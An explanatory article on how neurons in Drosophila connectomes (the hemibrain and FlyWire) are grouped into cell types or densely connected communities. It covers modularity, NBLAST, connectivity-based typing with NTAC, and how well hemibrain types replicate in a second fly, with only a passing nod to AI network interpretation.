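# Cell types and graph communities as units for analysing fly connectomes, with a comparison to AI networks

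## What does a fly connectome record, and in what two ways can its neurons be grouped?

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a brain and the synapses through which they signal to one another. Much connectome research concerns the fruit fly, *Drosophila melanogaster*, whose brain is small enough to image whole under an electron microscope yet supports flight, courtship, navigation and long-term memory. A map of more than a hundred thousand neurons is too large to read one neuron at a time, so researchers first sort the neurons into groups.

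Researchers can group the neurons in a fly connectome into cell types, whose members occupy the same position in the wiring, or into communities, whose members are wired to each other. The two groupings can lead to opposite conclusions about the same brain, and which one is the better unit of analysis is partly an empirical question. Researchers who try to interpret AI networks face a similar choice of unit.

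### From brain tissue to a graph

A neuron passes signals along fine branches. At a chemical synapse, a branch of one neuron releases a transmitter and a branch of another responds to it. Most fly synapses have one sender and several receivers. In *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain*, Scheffer, Xu and colleagues (2020) counted 9.5 million release sites and 64 million receiving sites in the tissue they imaged, or nearly seven receiving sites per release site. Researchers usually count each sender-receiver pair as one synapse. The cell bodies sit in a rind at the surface of the brain, and the synapses fill the interior, which anatomists divide into regions called neuropils.

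To turn this tissue into a graph, analysts make each neuron a node. If neuron *i* forms synapses onto neuron *j*, they draw an edge from *i* to *j*, weighted by the number of those synapses. The edges have a direction because chemical synapses do.

Synapse count is a fairly reasonable proxy for connection strength in flies. Scheffer and colleagues note that fly synapses vary much less in size than mammalian ones, and that flies strengthen a connection by adding synapses in parallel, whereas vertebrates enlarge existing ones. They also acknowledge that nobody has measured how strongly individual synapses act, so the true coupling between two neurons remains unknown.

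Such a graph leaves out electrical synapses, which the available images do not resolve, and glia, the non-neuronal cells of the brain. The hemibrain images also show no obvious sign of whether a synapse excites or inhibits its target, and for the later whole-brain map researchers had to predict each neuron's transmitter statistically. The graph also contains no record of activity, so any claim about what a group of neurons does needs other evidence or a model built on the wiring.

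### The hemibrain and FlyWire

Most of the evidence comes from two datasets. The first is the hemibrain, the 2020 map by Scheffer and colleagues. It covers 54% of the central brain's neuropils by volume, from one female fly, and contains about 25,000 neurons and 20 million synapses. As a graph, it has roughly 3 million edges. The map took more than 50 person-years of proofreading, in which people corrected the neuron shapes that software had traced through the images. Many neurons extend past the edges of the mapped volume, so counts differ slightly depending on how much truncation an analyst accepts.

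The second is FlyWire, a connectome of a whole female brain that Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024) described in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*. It has 139,255 neurons, 54.5 million synapses between them, and 78 neuropils. It includes both optic lobes, the large visual areas on either side of the head, which the hemibrain mostly lacks. In *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila*, Schlegel, Yin and colleagues (2024) report that the same graph has about 15.1 million weighted edges.

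Dorkenwald and colleagues report a much smaller number, 2,700,513 connections, because they keep only those with at least five synapses. Software detects the synapses and sometimes reports false ones, so connections of one or two synapses are the most likely to be spurious. The threshold removes more than four fifths of the edges. The counts also miss real synapses. The software found about 130 million synapses in the brain, but proofreaders could attach fewer than half of the receiving ends to a finished neuron. Edge weights in FlyWire are therefore better read as a large sample of the true counts.

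### Why nobody can reason about the whole graph

The fly's graph is hard to take apart because it is large and because most of its neurons can reach one another. *Network statistics of the whole-brain connectome of Drosophila* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2024) analysed an earlier snapshot of FlyWire with the five-synapse threshold applied. The graph is very sparse, with a probability of about 0.00016 that one randomly chosen neuron connects to another. Yet 93.3% of the neurons belong to a single strongly connected component, a set in which every neuron can be reached from every other along directed edges. The shortest path between two neurons in this component averages 4.42 steps and never exceeds 13.

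Following connections outward from an interesting neuron does not isolate a circuit, because four or five steps are enough to reach a typical neuron anywhere in the brain. Scheffer and colleagues compared the hemibrain with a standard electronic benchmark circuit that has about the same number of nodes. In the benchmark, a typical pair of components has about 60 others between them, whereas three quarters of all pairs of neurons in the hemibrain have fewer than three neurons between them, even when weak connections are ignored.

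Dorkenwald and colleagues simplify the connectome into a map of projections between 78 neuropils. Neuropils are regions of space, and one neuron often has synapses in several of them, so they group synapses rather than neurons. Neuropil borders are also partly arbitrary in the less studied parts of the brain, as Scheffer and colleagues acknowledge of the atlas they used.

Researchers who want a smaller graph disagree about whether to merge neurons by cell type or by community. Schlegel and colleagues collapse 131,811 neurons into 8,453 cell types, with one node per type, and expect the smaller graph to help people reason about the connectome. Grindrod, Lambiotte and Sahasrabuddhe (2024) argue in *Modularity, Hierarchical Flows and Symmetry of the Drosophila Connectome* that merging neurons into densely connected communities averages out noise in single edges while keeping the structure that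 matters at larger scales.

### Same partners, or partners of each other

A cell type is a set of neurons alike in shape, in the kinds of partners they connect to, or in both. Scheffer and colleagues also required their cell bodies to be in similar positions, and allowed a type to consist of a single neuron. They presume that neurons of the same type play similar roles in a circuit, which is why types are of interest.

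Two neurons of the same type have the same kinds of partners, but they need not share a single partner. For example, a neuron at the left edge of the visual field and another at the right edge may each receive input from the light-sensing pathway directly in front of them. Their partners are different cells, and the two neurons count as equivalent only because those partners are of the same type. The definition is circular because a neuron's type depends on the types of its partners. Algorithms that sort neurons into types have to handle this circularity. The definition also doesn't require members of a type to connect to each other.

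A community is a set of neurons more densely connected to each other than chance predicts. Newman and Girvan, in *Mixing patterns and community structure in networks*, gave an early version of this definition, dividing a network into groups with more edges inside them than between them. Kunin, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Modular Structure of the Drosophila Connectome*, assume that strongly interacting neurons are likely to form functional units, perhaps separate signalling paths or computations. That is plausible too, but the neurons in such a unit would work together, whereas neurons of the same cell type would do similar work.

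The vocabulary in the literature is misleading. Scheffer and colleagues use "community detection" for grouping nodes by *similar connectivity*, which is much closer to cell typing than to finding densely connected sets. This usage is partly justified because some methods search for both kinds of group at once. The method in *Mixture models and exploratory analysis in networks*, for example, finds groups whose members mostly link to each other, groups whose members mostly link elsewhere, and other patterns, without the user choosing in advance which pattern to look for. Below, "community" always means a densely connected set.

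A set of neurons can satisfy both definitions. The hemibrain contains 25 ER4d neurons, a type in a ring-shaped neuropil called the ellipsoid body. All 600 possible directed connections among them exist, with about 55 synapses in each. Scheffer and colleagues searched for this pattern among types with at least 20 members, but found only a few cases.

### Measuring density: classical modularity

"More than chance predicts" needs a number. Counting the edges that cross between groups will not do, because putting every neuron into one giant group brings that count to zero. *Finding community structure in networks using the eigenvectors of matrices* gives the remedy, which is to compare the count with what a random network would produce. Modularity, written *Q*, does this for a partition, that is, an assignment of every neuron to exactly one group. It is the share of connection weight that falls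 inside groups, minus the share expected if the connections were shuffled:

$$Q = \sum_{C} \left[ \frac{m_C}{m} - \left( \frac{K_C}{2m} \right)^2 \right]$$

The sum runs over the groups *C*. The total weight of all connections is *m*, and *m_C* is the weight of those with both ends inside group *C*. *K_C* is the total weight of the connections touching each neuron in the group, summed over those neurons, so a connection between two members counts twice.

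The squared term is the probability that both ends of a connection would belong to group *C* if every connection were cut in half and the loose ends were rejoined at random. Cutting leaves 2*m* ends, and a share *K_C*/2*m* of them belongs to *C*, so the probability is that share squared. This shuffling keeps each neuron's total weight but randomises which neurons it connects to, so having many synapses is not enough for a neuron to create a community.

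This classical formula ignores direction, so Kunin and colleagues added together the synapses running in both directions between each pair of neurons before searching the hemibrain. The resulting graph had 21,733 neurons and 2,872,500 undirected edges.

*Q* is zero when the grouping does no better than chance, and it can be negative. *Graph Theoretic and Motif Analyses of the Hippocampal Neuron Type Potential Connectome* treats values above 0.3 as noteworthy in practice and reports 0.53 for a division of the rodent hippocampus into four communities. The nodes in that analysis were 122 neuron types, so neurons can be grouped first into types and the types then grouped into communities.

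### A toy circuit

An example circuit has twelve neurons in four columns. Each column contains one neuron of each type, A, B and C, connected in a chain. A makes 10 synapses onto B, and B makes 10 onto C. The columns are not connected to each other. This is a greatly simplified model of the optic lobe, where similar small circuits repeat across the visual field.

Each column contains 20 synapses, so *m* is 80 and 2*m* is 160. Each A or C neuron touches 10 synapses, and each B neuron touches 20.

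| Partition | Group | Share of weight inside | Expected share | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By column | Each of the four columns | 20/80 = 0.25 | (40/160)² = 0.0625 | 0.1875 |
| By type | The four A neurons | 0 | (40/160)² = 0.0625 | −0.0625 |
| By type | The four B neurons | 0 | (80/160)² = 0.25 | −0.25 |
| By type | The four C neurons | 0 | (40/160)² = 0.0625 | −0.0625 |

The four columns contribute 0.1875 each, for a total modularity of 0.75. Grouping the neurons by the three types gives −0.375. Putting all twelve neurons in one group gives 0, and leaving each neuron in its own group gives about −0.09, so a program that maximises modularity would rank the grouping by type below both.

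Both partitions correctly describe the same graph, but they keep different information about it. Grouping by column shows that no signal crosses from one chain to the next. It loses the order within each chain, because when direction is ignored, a column that ran from C to A would score the same. Grouping by type keeps the order, A to B to C, but not which A feeds which B. Anyone who has both labels for every neuron can redraw the whole circuit. A low modularity score for cell types shows only that neurons of the same type tend not to connect to each other. The definition of a cell type doesn't require them to, so the low score is not evidence against the types.

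### Four tests of a useful unit

If both groupings can be true, we have to choose between them by what each is useful for. Four tests seem fair, each based on how Schlegel and colleagues use cell types or what they claim about them.

A useful unit should recur in another brain. Each connectome comes from one fly, and a grouping that fits only that fly describes an individual. Schlegel and colleagues therefore include recurrence across brains in their definition of a cell type. In the toy case, a second fly with five columns would still have types A, B and C, but one of its columns would have no counterpart in the first fly.

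A grouping should also describe the wiring compactly, so that someone who knows only the groups and the connections between them can reconstruct most of the graph. Having few groups is not enough, because a description of the toy circuit as four unconnected columns is very short but leaves out the wiring inside each column.

The third test is whether the unit predicts activity or behaviour, which are outside the graph. Schlegel and colleagues cite a model of large parts of the fly's visual system that needed only 734 free parameters because neurons of the same type could share them.

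Last, experimenters should be able to find the unit in a living fly, then record from it, switch it on or silence it. They mostly do this with genetic driver lines, which are fly strains in which a chosen pattern of gene expression marks a particular set of neurons.

This list comes from advocates of cell types and may favour them. The first three tests seem fairly neutral, since a community could also recur, compress the wiring and predict activity. The fourth is less neutral because driver lines pick out neurons by the genes they express. That suits a type whose members are alike, but a community that mixes dozens of types might need dozens of lines at once.

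## How are neurons sorted into types by their connections?

Sorting neurons by their connections is circular, because each neuron's type depends on the types of its partners, so researchers need a starting point. In the hemibrain, researchers started with the shapes of neurons and used connections mainly to refine the result. In the optic lobe of FlyWire, researchers also started with shape but gave connections priority when the two disagreed. A more recent program uses connections alone.

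### Counting partners by cell or by type

Suppose that an analyst has the wiring of the toy circuit, with its four A-to-B-to-C columns, but not the labels. To judge whether two neurons are alike, the analyst can list how many synapses each makes onto every other neuron and how many it receives from each, and then measure how far the two lists overlap. A common measure is the weighted Jaccard distance. For lists *x* and *y* it is

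$$d(x,y) = 1 - \frac{\sum_t \min(x_t,\, y_t)}{\sum_t \max(x_t,\, y_t)}$$

where *t* runs over the entries of the lists. The numerator adds up the smaller of the two counts at each entry, and the denominator adds up the larger. Identical lists are at distance 0, and lists with no overlap are at distance 1.

The A neuron in the first column makes 10 synapses onto the B neuron in that column, and the A neuron in the second column makes 10 onto the B neuron in the second. The two A neurons share no partners, so the smaller counts add up to 0, the larger counts add up to 20, and the distance is 1. By this measure, two A neurons differ as much from each other as an A neuron does from a C neuron. If the analyst counts synapses by the partner's type instead, both A neurons have 10 synapses onto type B and no others. The smaller and larger counts then both add up to 10, and the distance is 0.

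Counting synapses by type gives the right answer, but the analyst first has to know which neurons are B neurons, and B neurons are identified by their input from A and output to C. Analysts usually start by guessing some types, then count synapses by those types, use the counts to improve the types, and count again. The reliability of the final types depends partly on where the first guess came from.

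### The hemibrain: shape first, then connections

Scheffer and colleagues began with the neurons' developmental origin. Each fly neuron sends a single fibre from its cell body into the brain's interior, and the fibres of neurons descended from the same stem cell tend to run in the same bundle. Scheffer and colleagues found 192 such bundles on the right side of the central brain and, with a few exceptions, sorted the neurons of each bundle separately. Two neurons from different stem cells therefore usually count as different types even if they look nearly the same.

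Within a bundle, they first grouped neurons by shape with a program called NBLAST. Costa, Manton and colleagues (2016), in *NBLAST*, describe how it works. The program needs neurons that researchers have already aligned to a standard brain. It cuts each neuron into short segments and records the position and direction of each one. For every segment of one neuron it finds the nearest segment of the other, and it scores the pair by how close together and how nearly parallel the two segments are:

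$$\text{score} = \log_2 \frac{p_{\text{match}}}{p_{\text{rand}}}$$

Here *p*_match is the probability of that distance and angle in two neurons of the same type, and *p*_rand is the probability in two random neurons. Costa and colleagues estimated the first from 150 olfactory projection neurons, which carry smell information to higher brain centres and have unusually clear types, and the second from 5,000 random pairs. The program adds up the scores over all segments. A total above zero means that the match is more typical of two neurons of the same type than of a random pair. A small neuron can match part of a large one very well, so Costa and colleagues recommend averaging the scores in both directions.

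The method is fast, taking about two milliseconds per pair, and can be very accurate. When Costa and colleagues looked up the best match for each olfactory projection neuron among more than 16,000 neurons, the match had the wrong type in only eight cases, an error rate of 2.4%. This test favoured the method because they had calibrated the scores on the same class of neuron. But they also recovered the known types of Kenyon cells, the neurons in which the fly stores memories of smells, without having calibrated the scores on those cells.

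After NBLAST, Scheffer and colleagues used CBLAST, a program they wrote to compare neurons by how their inputs and outputs are distributed across cell types. They call this "a circular requirement" because the types must exist before the program can run. CBLAST therefore starts from provisional groups based on the neurons' shapes or the brain regions where they have inputs and outputs. It plots the neurons by similarity, an expert uses the plot to correct the groups, and the program runs again. This repeats until further rounds change nothing. People then review the types by eye.

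Scheffer and colleagues decided against fitting a stochastic block model, in which the chance of a connection depends only on which groups the two neurons belong to. They found such methods hard for an expert to steer and their results hard to interpret. They also wanted to treat a neuron and its mirror image on the other side of the brain as the same type, which standard methods do not allow for.

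CBLAST could separate neurons that NBLAST could not. For example, PEN1 and PEN2 neurons, which belong to the fly's navigation system, have almost the same shape but receive quite different inputs, and earlier recordings had shown that their activity also differs. But most of the hemibrain's types are based on shape. Schlegel and colleagues count 5,235 types after the shape stage and 5,620 after the connectivity stage, of which 640 came from splitting by connectivity. This implies that connectivity divided about 255 of the shape types and left the other 95% unchanged. (Scheffer and colleagues' totals for the two stages are slightly lower, at 5,229 and 5,609.)

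The splits were also the least reproducible part of the work, since Schlegel and colleagues could re-identify only 14% of the 640 in FlyWire. Scheffer and colleagues had split doubtful cases on purpose. Researchers can later merge two types that turn out to be one and reinterpret older results, but if one type turns out to be two, nobody can tell which of them an older experiment studied.

### The optic lobe: 38,500 neurons in 227 types

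NBLAST works poorly in the optic lobe because it relies on position, and a type there can repeat hundreds of times across the visual field. *Neuronal parts list and wiring diagram for a visual system* (Matsliah, Yu and colleagues, 2024) sorted into types the roughly 38,500 neurons in FlyWire's right optic lobe that have at least 95% of their synapses within the optic lobes.

People first guessed the neurons' types mainly from their shapes. Volunteers from fly laboratories labelled neurons of known types, and citizen scientists from Eyewire, an online brain-mapping game, joined them later. Image analysts at Princeton then finished labelling the known types and proposed new ones. Connections also played some part at this stage. For example, because neurons of the same type often share targets, the citizen scientists used a script that took one neuron and listed the others that synapse onto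 its targets.

Shape eventually stopped being enough, and Matsliah and colleagues turned to connections. For each neuron *i* and each type *t* they counted the synapses that the neuron makes onto that type and the synapses that it receives from it:

$$O_{it} = \sum_j w_{ij}A_{jt}, \qquad I_{ti} = \sum_j A_{jt}\,w_{ji}$$

The weight *w_ij* is the number of synapses from neuron *i* to neuron *j*, and *A_jt* is 1 if neuron *j* belongs to type *t* and 0 if it doesn't. The final list has *T* = 227 types, so each neuron has a vector of 454 numbers, two for each type. A neuron's own type counts the same as any other. Two neurons can have similar vectors because both connect to their own type, but a connection between the two doesn't in itself make their vectors more similar. This is the main difference from a search for communities.

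Matsliah and colleagues compared the vectors by weighted Jaccard distance, which is sensitive to missed synapses. If the software had found only 5 of one A neuron's 10 synapses in the toy circuit, that neuron would be at distance 0.5 from its neighbour even with partners counted by type. Cosine similarity compares only the proportions of a vector, so it would treat the two neurons as identical. But Matsliah and colleagues found that Jaccard distance worked better in practice when most entries of the vectors were zero.

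Matsliah and colleagues then used hierarchical clustering to revise the types. The algorithm starts with each neuron in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose members are closest on average, producing a tree that analysts can cut into groups. They looked for splits in types that the image analysts had doubted, that had suspiciously many neurons, or whose vectors were widely spread. They looked for merges among types that covered little of the visual field or had nearly the same vectors. Changing one type alters the vectors of every neuron connected to it, so they recomputed the vectors after each revision and repeated the process.

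Tm5 neurons had forced the change of method, because experts had struggled to divide them into the three types known from earlier work. Like other Tm neurons, they run from the medulla to the lobula, two neuropils of the optic lobe. Sorting them by their connections gave six types. Of the known types, Tm5a and Tm5b receive input from R7 and Tm5c from R8, both photoreceptors the fly uses for colour vision. The three new types have similar shapes but receive little or no input from photoreceptors. Earlier researchers had found Tm5 neurons by labelling cells that make the receptor for the photoreceptors' transmitter, and they presumably missed the new types because those neurons don't make that receptor.

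Most TmY14 neurons send an axon into the central brain, but in some the axon turns back on the way and ends in the medulla. The two groups look like different types. But the axon has few synapses in either case, so their connection vectors are much the same, and Matsliah and colleagues kept them as one type.

A conspicuous branch with few synapses can accompany a real difference in type. A type called Li11 seemed to include a neuron with an extra axon into the central brain. The axon was probably an accident of development, because the matching neuron in the hemibrain lacks it. But the neuron also had different partners from the rest of Li11 in the lobula, where most of its connections lie, so Matsliah and colleagues concluded that it belonged to another type.

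The sorting reduces about 38,500 neurons to 227 types. A table of connections between neurons would have about 1.5 billion entries, most of them zero, while the table of connections between types has 51,529.

### How good are the optic lobe types?

To check the types, Matsliah and colleagues computed a centre for each type by averaging its members' vectors after discarding extreme values. For 98% of neurons, the nearest centre was that of their own type. They reviewed a sample of the exceptions and found that most were mistakes by human annotators, usually from inattention. After correcting these, they estimate that between 98% and 99.9% of the assignments are right.

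Neurons of one type are still far from identical. The average distance from a neuron to its type's centre is below 0.6 for almost all types. This is a loose bound, since by the Jaccard formula a neuron at distance 0.6 shares only 40% of its weight with the centre. Neurons belong to the same type because they are closer to that type's centre than to any other.

As a second check, Matsliah and colleagues used a program to search for a short rule for each type, made up of the combination of up to five input types and five output types that best picked out its members. The rule for T5b, one of the fly's motion-detecting types, is that a neuron receives input from Tm9 and sends output to Am1 and LPi15. 99% of T5b neurons fit this rule, and 99% of the neurons that fit it are T5b. The rules use five partner types on average and have an average *F*-score of 0.93. The *F*-score combines the share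 of a type's neurons that fit its rule with the share of neurons fitting the rule that belong to the type. The best rules became substantially worse when the types of a small fraction of neurons were swapped at random, which suggests that the program would not find equally good rules for any grouping.

Both checks measure whether the types are consistent with each other, and a wrong set of types can pass them. Suppose an analyst splits each type in the toy circuit in two, so that the A neurons in the first two columns form one type and the A neurons in the last two form another, and likewise for B and C. The split only records which side of the circuit a neuron is on. Yet every neuron now has exactly the same vector as the other member of its type, and a distance of 1 from every neuron outside it, so the reassignment check would give 100% and short rules would identify every type perfectly.

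Matsliah and colleagues guard against this by checking how the neurons of each type are spread across the visual field. The visual system has to detect the same things in all parts of the field, so the neurons of a type should generally cover it fairly evenly. If a split produces two types that each cover the field, they accept it. If it produces two sets of neurons scattered at random, they treat the split as noise. If one set covers the upper half of the field and the other covers the lower half without overlap, they merge the two again. This last rule would undo the false split in the toy circuit.

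They call coverage an independent validation because the vectors contain no coordinates. But they also used coverage to decide which splits and merges to keep, so it is only partly independent of the final types, and good coverage among the surviving types is unsurprising. Coverage is most convincing as evidence when a clustering produced it before anyone selected for it.

The best-known split, of Tm5 cells into six types, also doesn't pass the test yet. The types seem to be scattered at random, which would normally count against them. Matsliah and colleagues suggest that their positions follow the two kinds of column in the fly's eye, called pale and yellow, whose photoreceptors differ in colour sensitivity. They could not check this because the software had missed many of the photoreceptors' synapses. For now, the evidence for the six types is their connections.

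### NTAC: typing without shapes

Matsliah and colleagues expected that neurons could be sorted into types without using shape at any stage, and left this for later work. Schwartzman, Jourdan and colleagues (2025) took it up in *Connectivity Is All You Need*, using a program called NTAC (Neuronal Type Assignment from Connectivity). Matsliah is one of the paper's four authors. *Nature Communications* published the final version in January 2026, according to JAIST (2026), Schwartzman's institute, but the accuracy figures here are from the 2025 preprint.

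NTAC has a seeded version, for connectomes in which experts have already typed some of the neurons. It needs at least one example of each type and works as follows:

1. Give all the untyped neurons the same arbitrary label.
2. Count each neuron's synapses to and from every label, as Matsliah and colleagues did.
3. Give each untyped neuron the label of the expert-typed neuron closest to it in Jaccard distance.
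4. Return to step 2 with the new labels.

The first round of labels is poor, because most neurons' partners still have the arbitrary label. As more partners get correct labels, the counts become more informative. Schwartzman and colleagues ran 15 rounds in their tests, but they say in slides on the program that about ten are enough and that a whole fly brain takes about ten minutes on a Mac.

Accuracy was measured as the share of neurons whose label matched the experts' type, and NTAC was compared with methods that used NBLAST's shape scores.

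| Neurons | Share typed in advance | NTAC accuracy | Accuracy with NBLAST scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual system | 2% | Over 95% | Below 50%, even with 35% typed |
| Central brain | 80% | 87% | About the same as NTAC |
| Visual system | None | About 70% | Not reported |
| Right optic lobe only | None | 75% | Below 10% |

NTAC does best where types have many members. In the optic lobes, a type has more than 100 neurons on average, so labelling 1% of the neurons is enough to provide an example of each type. In the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord, the average is 4.5, so experts would have to label about a fifth of the neurons. Most types in the central brain are smaller still. When Schwartzman and colleagues chose the examples at random, without making sure that every type had one, accuracy barely changed in the optic lobes but fell in the central brain. NTAC can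 also list the five most likely types for each neuron. The right type is on that list more than 90% of the time in every region, which would help an expert finishing a partly typed connectome.

The unseeded version has no examples to start from, but graph theorists have known since the 1970s how to sort without examples when the data are perfect. The method starts with all the neurons in one group, then splits it so that two neurons stay together only if they have exactly the same synapse counts to and from every existing group. It repeats this until no group splits. In the toy circuit, an A neuron sends 10 synapses and receives none, a B neuron sends 10 and receives 10, and a C neuron sends none and receives 10. One round therefore separates the neurons into exactly the three types, and further rounds don't split them.

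This procedure fails on real data. If the software misses one of the synapses from A to B in the first column, those two neurons no longer match their counterparts and each form their own group. In the next round, the C neuron in that column also splits off because its input now comes from a different group, so a single missed synapse turns three types into six. Schwartzman and colleagues say that exact matching in a fly connectome would produce nearly as many groups as neurons.

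They therefore look for groups whose members have *almost* the same counts. Given a number of groups *k*, the aim is to make the following cost as small as possible:

$$\text{cost} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \sum_{v \in C_i} d\big(f(v), M_i\big)$$

The vector *f(v)* contains the synapse counts of neuron *v* to and from each group, and *M_i* is the centre of group *C_i*. Ordinary clustering programs assume that the vectors stay fixed, but here they change whenever the groups do. NTAC therefore adds one group at a time. It starts with all the neurons in one group. For each neuron, it calculates how much the cost would fall if that neuron became the centre of a new group and the neurons closer to it than to their present centres joined that group. It makes the best candidate a new seed, runs the seeded version, replaces each seed with the neuron nearest the centre of its group, and repeats these steps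 until there are *k* groups.

This took about three and a half hours on the visual system, or two if the program considered only a tenth of the neurons as possible seeds. The program doesn't name its groups, so Schwartzman and colleagues matched them to the experts' types in whatever way gave the most agreement. The resulting agreement was 70 to 75%. Putting all the neurons in one group would score only about 2%, because even the largest optic lobe types contain only a little over 800 of the 38,500 neurons.

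The unseeded version still needs the number of types as an input, and the tests used the true number. Adding groups up to that number sometimes made the answer worse. The running time also grows with the square of the number of types, which is a problem in the central brain, where there are thousands. Schwartzman and colleagues report 52% accuracy for the whole brain, but this is weak evidence because elsewhere they leave out the whole-brain and central-brain results, saying the program took too long to run.

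Both versions of NTAC tend to mislabel neurons at the edge of a partial connectome, where some of their partners are missing. In one restricted set of optic lobe neurons, several types could not be told apart by connectivity, although NTAC could separate them in larger datasets. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* mentions the same weakness and describes a method that uses NBLAST to narrow down each neuron's possible types by shape, then compares the neuron's connections with the averages for those types in FlyWire.

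### Is the typing circular?

The circularity of the definition is harmless in itself. Many problems have unknowns that depend on each other, and the toy circuit shows that one can start with no types and arrive at the right ones. A more serious worry is that the final types may depend on the initial ones. Matsliah and colleagues started from types that people had defined by shape, and a different first guess might have led to a different, equally consistent set of 227 types.

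NTAC's unseeded results are good evidence that the experts' types are not left over from an arbitrary first guess, at least for the visual system. The program had no access to shapes or labels and still put about seven in ten neurons where the experts had. Schwartzman and colleagues also found that partitions tended to be more accurate the better they met NTAC's objective, and that the one that met it best was close to the most accurate the program produced. With NBLAST scores, by contrast, the clustering agreed less with the experts the better it met its own objective. So the wiring by itself favours groups much like the experts' types.

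The evidence is weaker than the percentage suggests. The experts' types are not an independent standard, because Matsliah and colleagues had revised them with the same kind of vector and the same distance that NTAC uses. NTAC's even better performance on a male fly's visual system provides some support, but the Janelia Research Campus team that typed those neurons had also used connectivity to refine its types. Accuracy counted by neurons can also hide failures on types with few neurons. In FlyWire's right optic lobe, 28 types have at least 720 neurons each and together contain more than half of the total. A program could get all of these right, do poorly on the other 199 types, and still reach 75%.

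Types in the central brain, by contrast, are defined mainly by shape, so the circularity objection hardly applies to them, but connectivity has done little to confirm them either. NTAC has no convincing unseeded result there. Over 2,000 of the hemibrain's types consist of a single neuron, which has no other member of its type to resemble. Clustering one hemisphere cannot show that such a neuron is a type rather than an individual peculiarity. Showing that requires finding the neuron again on the other side of the brain or in another fly.

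## Do the same types turn up in another fly?

Most do, but researchers could not find about a third of the types proposed from the hemibrain in a second fly. About 90% of the proposed types were new and came from one hemisphere of one animal. Schlegel and colleagues therefore treated each type as a prediction. If the type was real, both hemispheres of FlyWire, which comes from a different female, should contain a distinct group of neurons with the same properties.

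### Testing 5,235 predictions

Schlegel and colleagues first warped the hemibrain neurons to fit the FlyWire brain. They then used NBLAST, which scores similarity of shape, to compare each one with about 84,000 FlyWire neurons that have branches in the same region. People checked the candidate matches by eye and accepted only those they were confident about. The accepted matches gave the two brains a shared set of type names. With these names, the team could count every neuron's synapses by partner type and use the counts to cluster neurons from both brains together. They used this clustering to settle difficult cases.

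The list they tested was the 5,235 types from the hemibrain's shape stage.

| Result in FlyWire | Hemibrain types | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Found as proposed | 2,920 | 56% |
| Found after merging or splitting | 664 | 13% |
| Not re-identified | 1,651 | 32% |

About 7% of the types had to be merged with others because the distinction between them did not hold across both brains. Another 5% had to be split, for example because the edge of the hemibrain had cut off the branch that distinguished two types. After these revisions, the 3,584 types that Schlegel and colleagues had found became 3,643 consensus cell types, containing 43,737 neurons across the three hemispheres.

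Individual neurons were found again in the second fly much more often than types were. From a sample of matches, Schlegel and colleagues estimate that 99% of hemibrain neurons have a counterpart of very similar shape in FlyWire. Nearly all the neurons of the 1,651 missing types are therefore present in FlyWire, but the boundaries researchers had drawn to divide them into types did not recur.

Types with a single neuron per hemisphere are among the most reliable, although they looked doubtful when there was only one hemisphere to study. They make up 59% of the matched types. When a type had one neuron on each side of FlyWire, the hemibrain had more than one neuron of that type in only 3% of cases.

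### Why a third of the types disappeared

Truncation at the edge of the hemibrain is part of the explanation, since Schlegel and colleagues had much more success with neurons that were entirely inside the volume, but they don't think it is the main cause.

Over-splitting was a larger problem. Where several similar types lay next to each other, one FlyWire neuron might match two hemibrain types equally well, a second neuron might match one of those and a third type, and so on, with no obvious place to divide them. Scheffer and colleagues had split doubtful cases, assuming later researchers could merge them. But when Schlegel and colleagues clustered the unmatched neurons from both brains together, the clusters often separated neurons of one hemibrain type and combined them with neurons of another, so merging whole types could not correct the boundaries.

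A boundary between cell types can reflect the quirks of one animal. Suppose the four A neurons in the toy circuit make 6, 7, 13 and 14 synapses onto B neurons. An analyst with only this fly may split the A neurons into two types at the wide gap between 7 and 13. In a second fly the counts are 6, 10, 10 and 14, and the gap is gone. Repeated rounds of typing make the mistake worse, because once there are two A types, the B neurons also seem to differ in which type they receive input from.

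This is probably why Schlegel and colleagues could find only 14% of the 640 types that came from splitting by connectivity. They warn that repeated connectivity typing within a single dataset can select features peculiar to that dataset. But the figure is a harsh test of connectivity, because researchers had used connectivity only for the fine distinctions that remained after sorting by shape, and such hard cases would have had a lower success rate under any method.

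Schlegel and colleagues conclude that shape is a more robust criterion than connectivity but sometimes a less precise one. They also object to using connectivity alone, because two neurons can have similar partners yet descend from different stem cells or release different transmitters, and they would not count such neurons as one type. For a new connectome, they advise matching the obvious cases by shape, then using the shared type names to compare connections across brains.

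More work does recover some of the missing types. In *A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes*, Schlegel, Yin and colleagues (2023) found 3,237 hemibrain types in an earlier version of the analysis, about 350 fewer than in the final version. But they came to think that most of the remaining types needed new boundaries, which required a new definition of a cell type.

### A definition that needs two brains

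Under the new definition, each neuron in a cell type must be more similar to some group of neurons in a second brain than to any other neuron in its own brain. Taken literally, this is too strict for types with many members, because two neighbouring neurons of the same type may be more similar to each other than to any neuron in another fly. In practice, Schlegel and colleagues apply the definition to groups of neurons, using a rule for cutting a clustering tree.

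Cutting the tree near the top gives a few broad types, and cutting it near the bottom gives many narrow ones. A tree built from one hemisphere gives little guidance about where to cut. Schlegel and colleagues cluster neurons from the hemibrain and both sides of FlyWire together, then take the smallest clusters that meet two conditions:

1. The cluster contains neurons from all three hemispheres.
2. Each hemisphere contributes roughly the same number of neurons.

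In the A neuron example, clustering the two flies together gives groups around 6, 10 and 14 synapses. The middle group has no neurons from the first fly, and each of the others has two from the first fly and one from the second. The analyst therefore leaves all eight neurons in one type. The rule works because a connectome contains every neuron in the region. If researchers had only a random sample from each brain, a neuron's counterpart might be missing because they had not sampled it.

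The rule sometimes supports a finer division. Each of the three hemispheres has six neurons of a type called AOTU063. All 18 form one group by shape but two by connectivity, and each of the two has the same number of neurons from every hemisphere, so Schlegel and colleagues conclude that AOTU063 should be split. A division that only separated the hemibrain neurons from the FlyWire neurons would fail the first condition.

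Schlegel and colleagues then retyped two large groups of neurons in the fan-shaped body, part of the fly's navigation centre, without using the hemibrain's types. The 357 neurons of the first group, FC1–3, sit side by side in columns, so NBLAST, which relies on position, doesn't suit them. They clustered these neurons by connectivity alone and obtained seven types, adjusting one cluster by hand. Five of these each match a single hemibrain type, and the other two each merge several. Connectivity alone can therefore define types for at least some neurons, provided that the types are required to hold in more than one brain.

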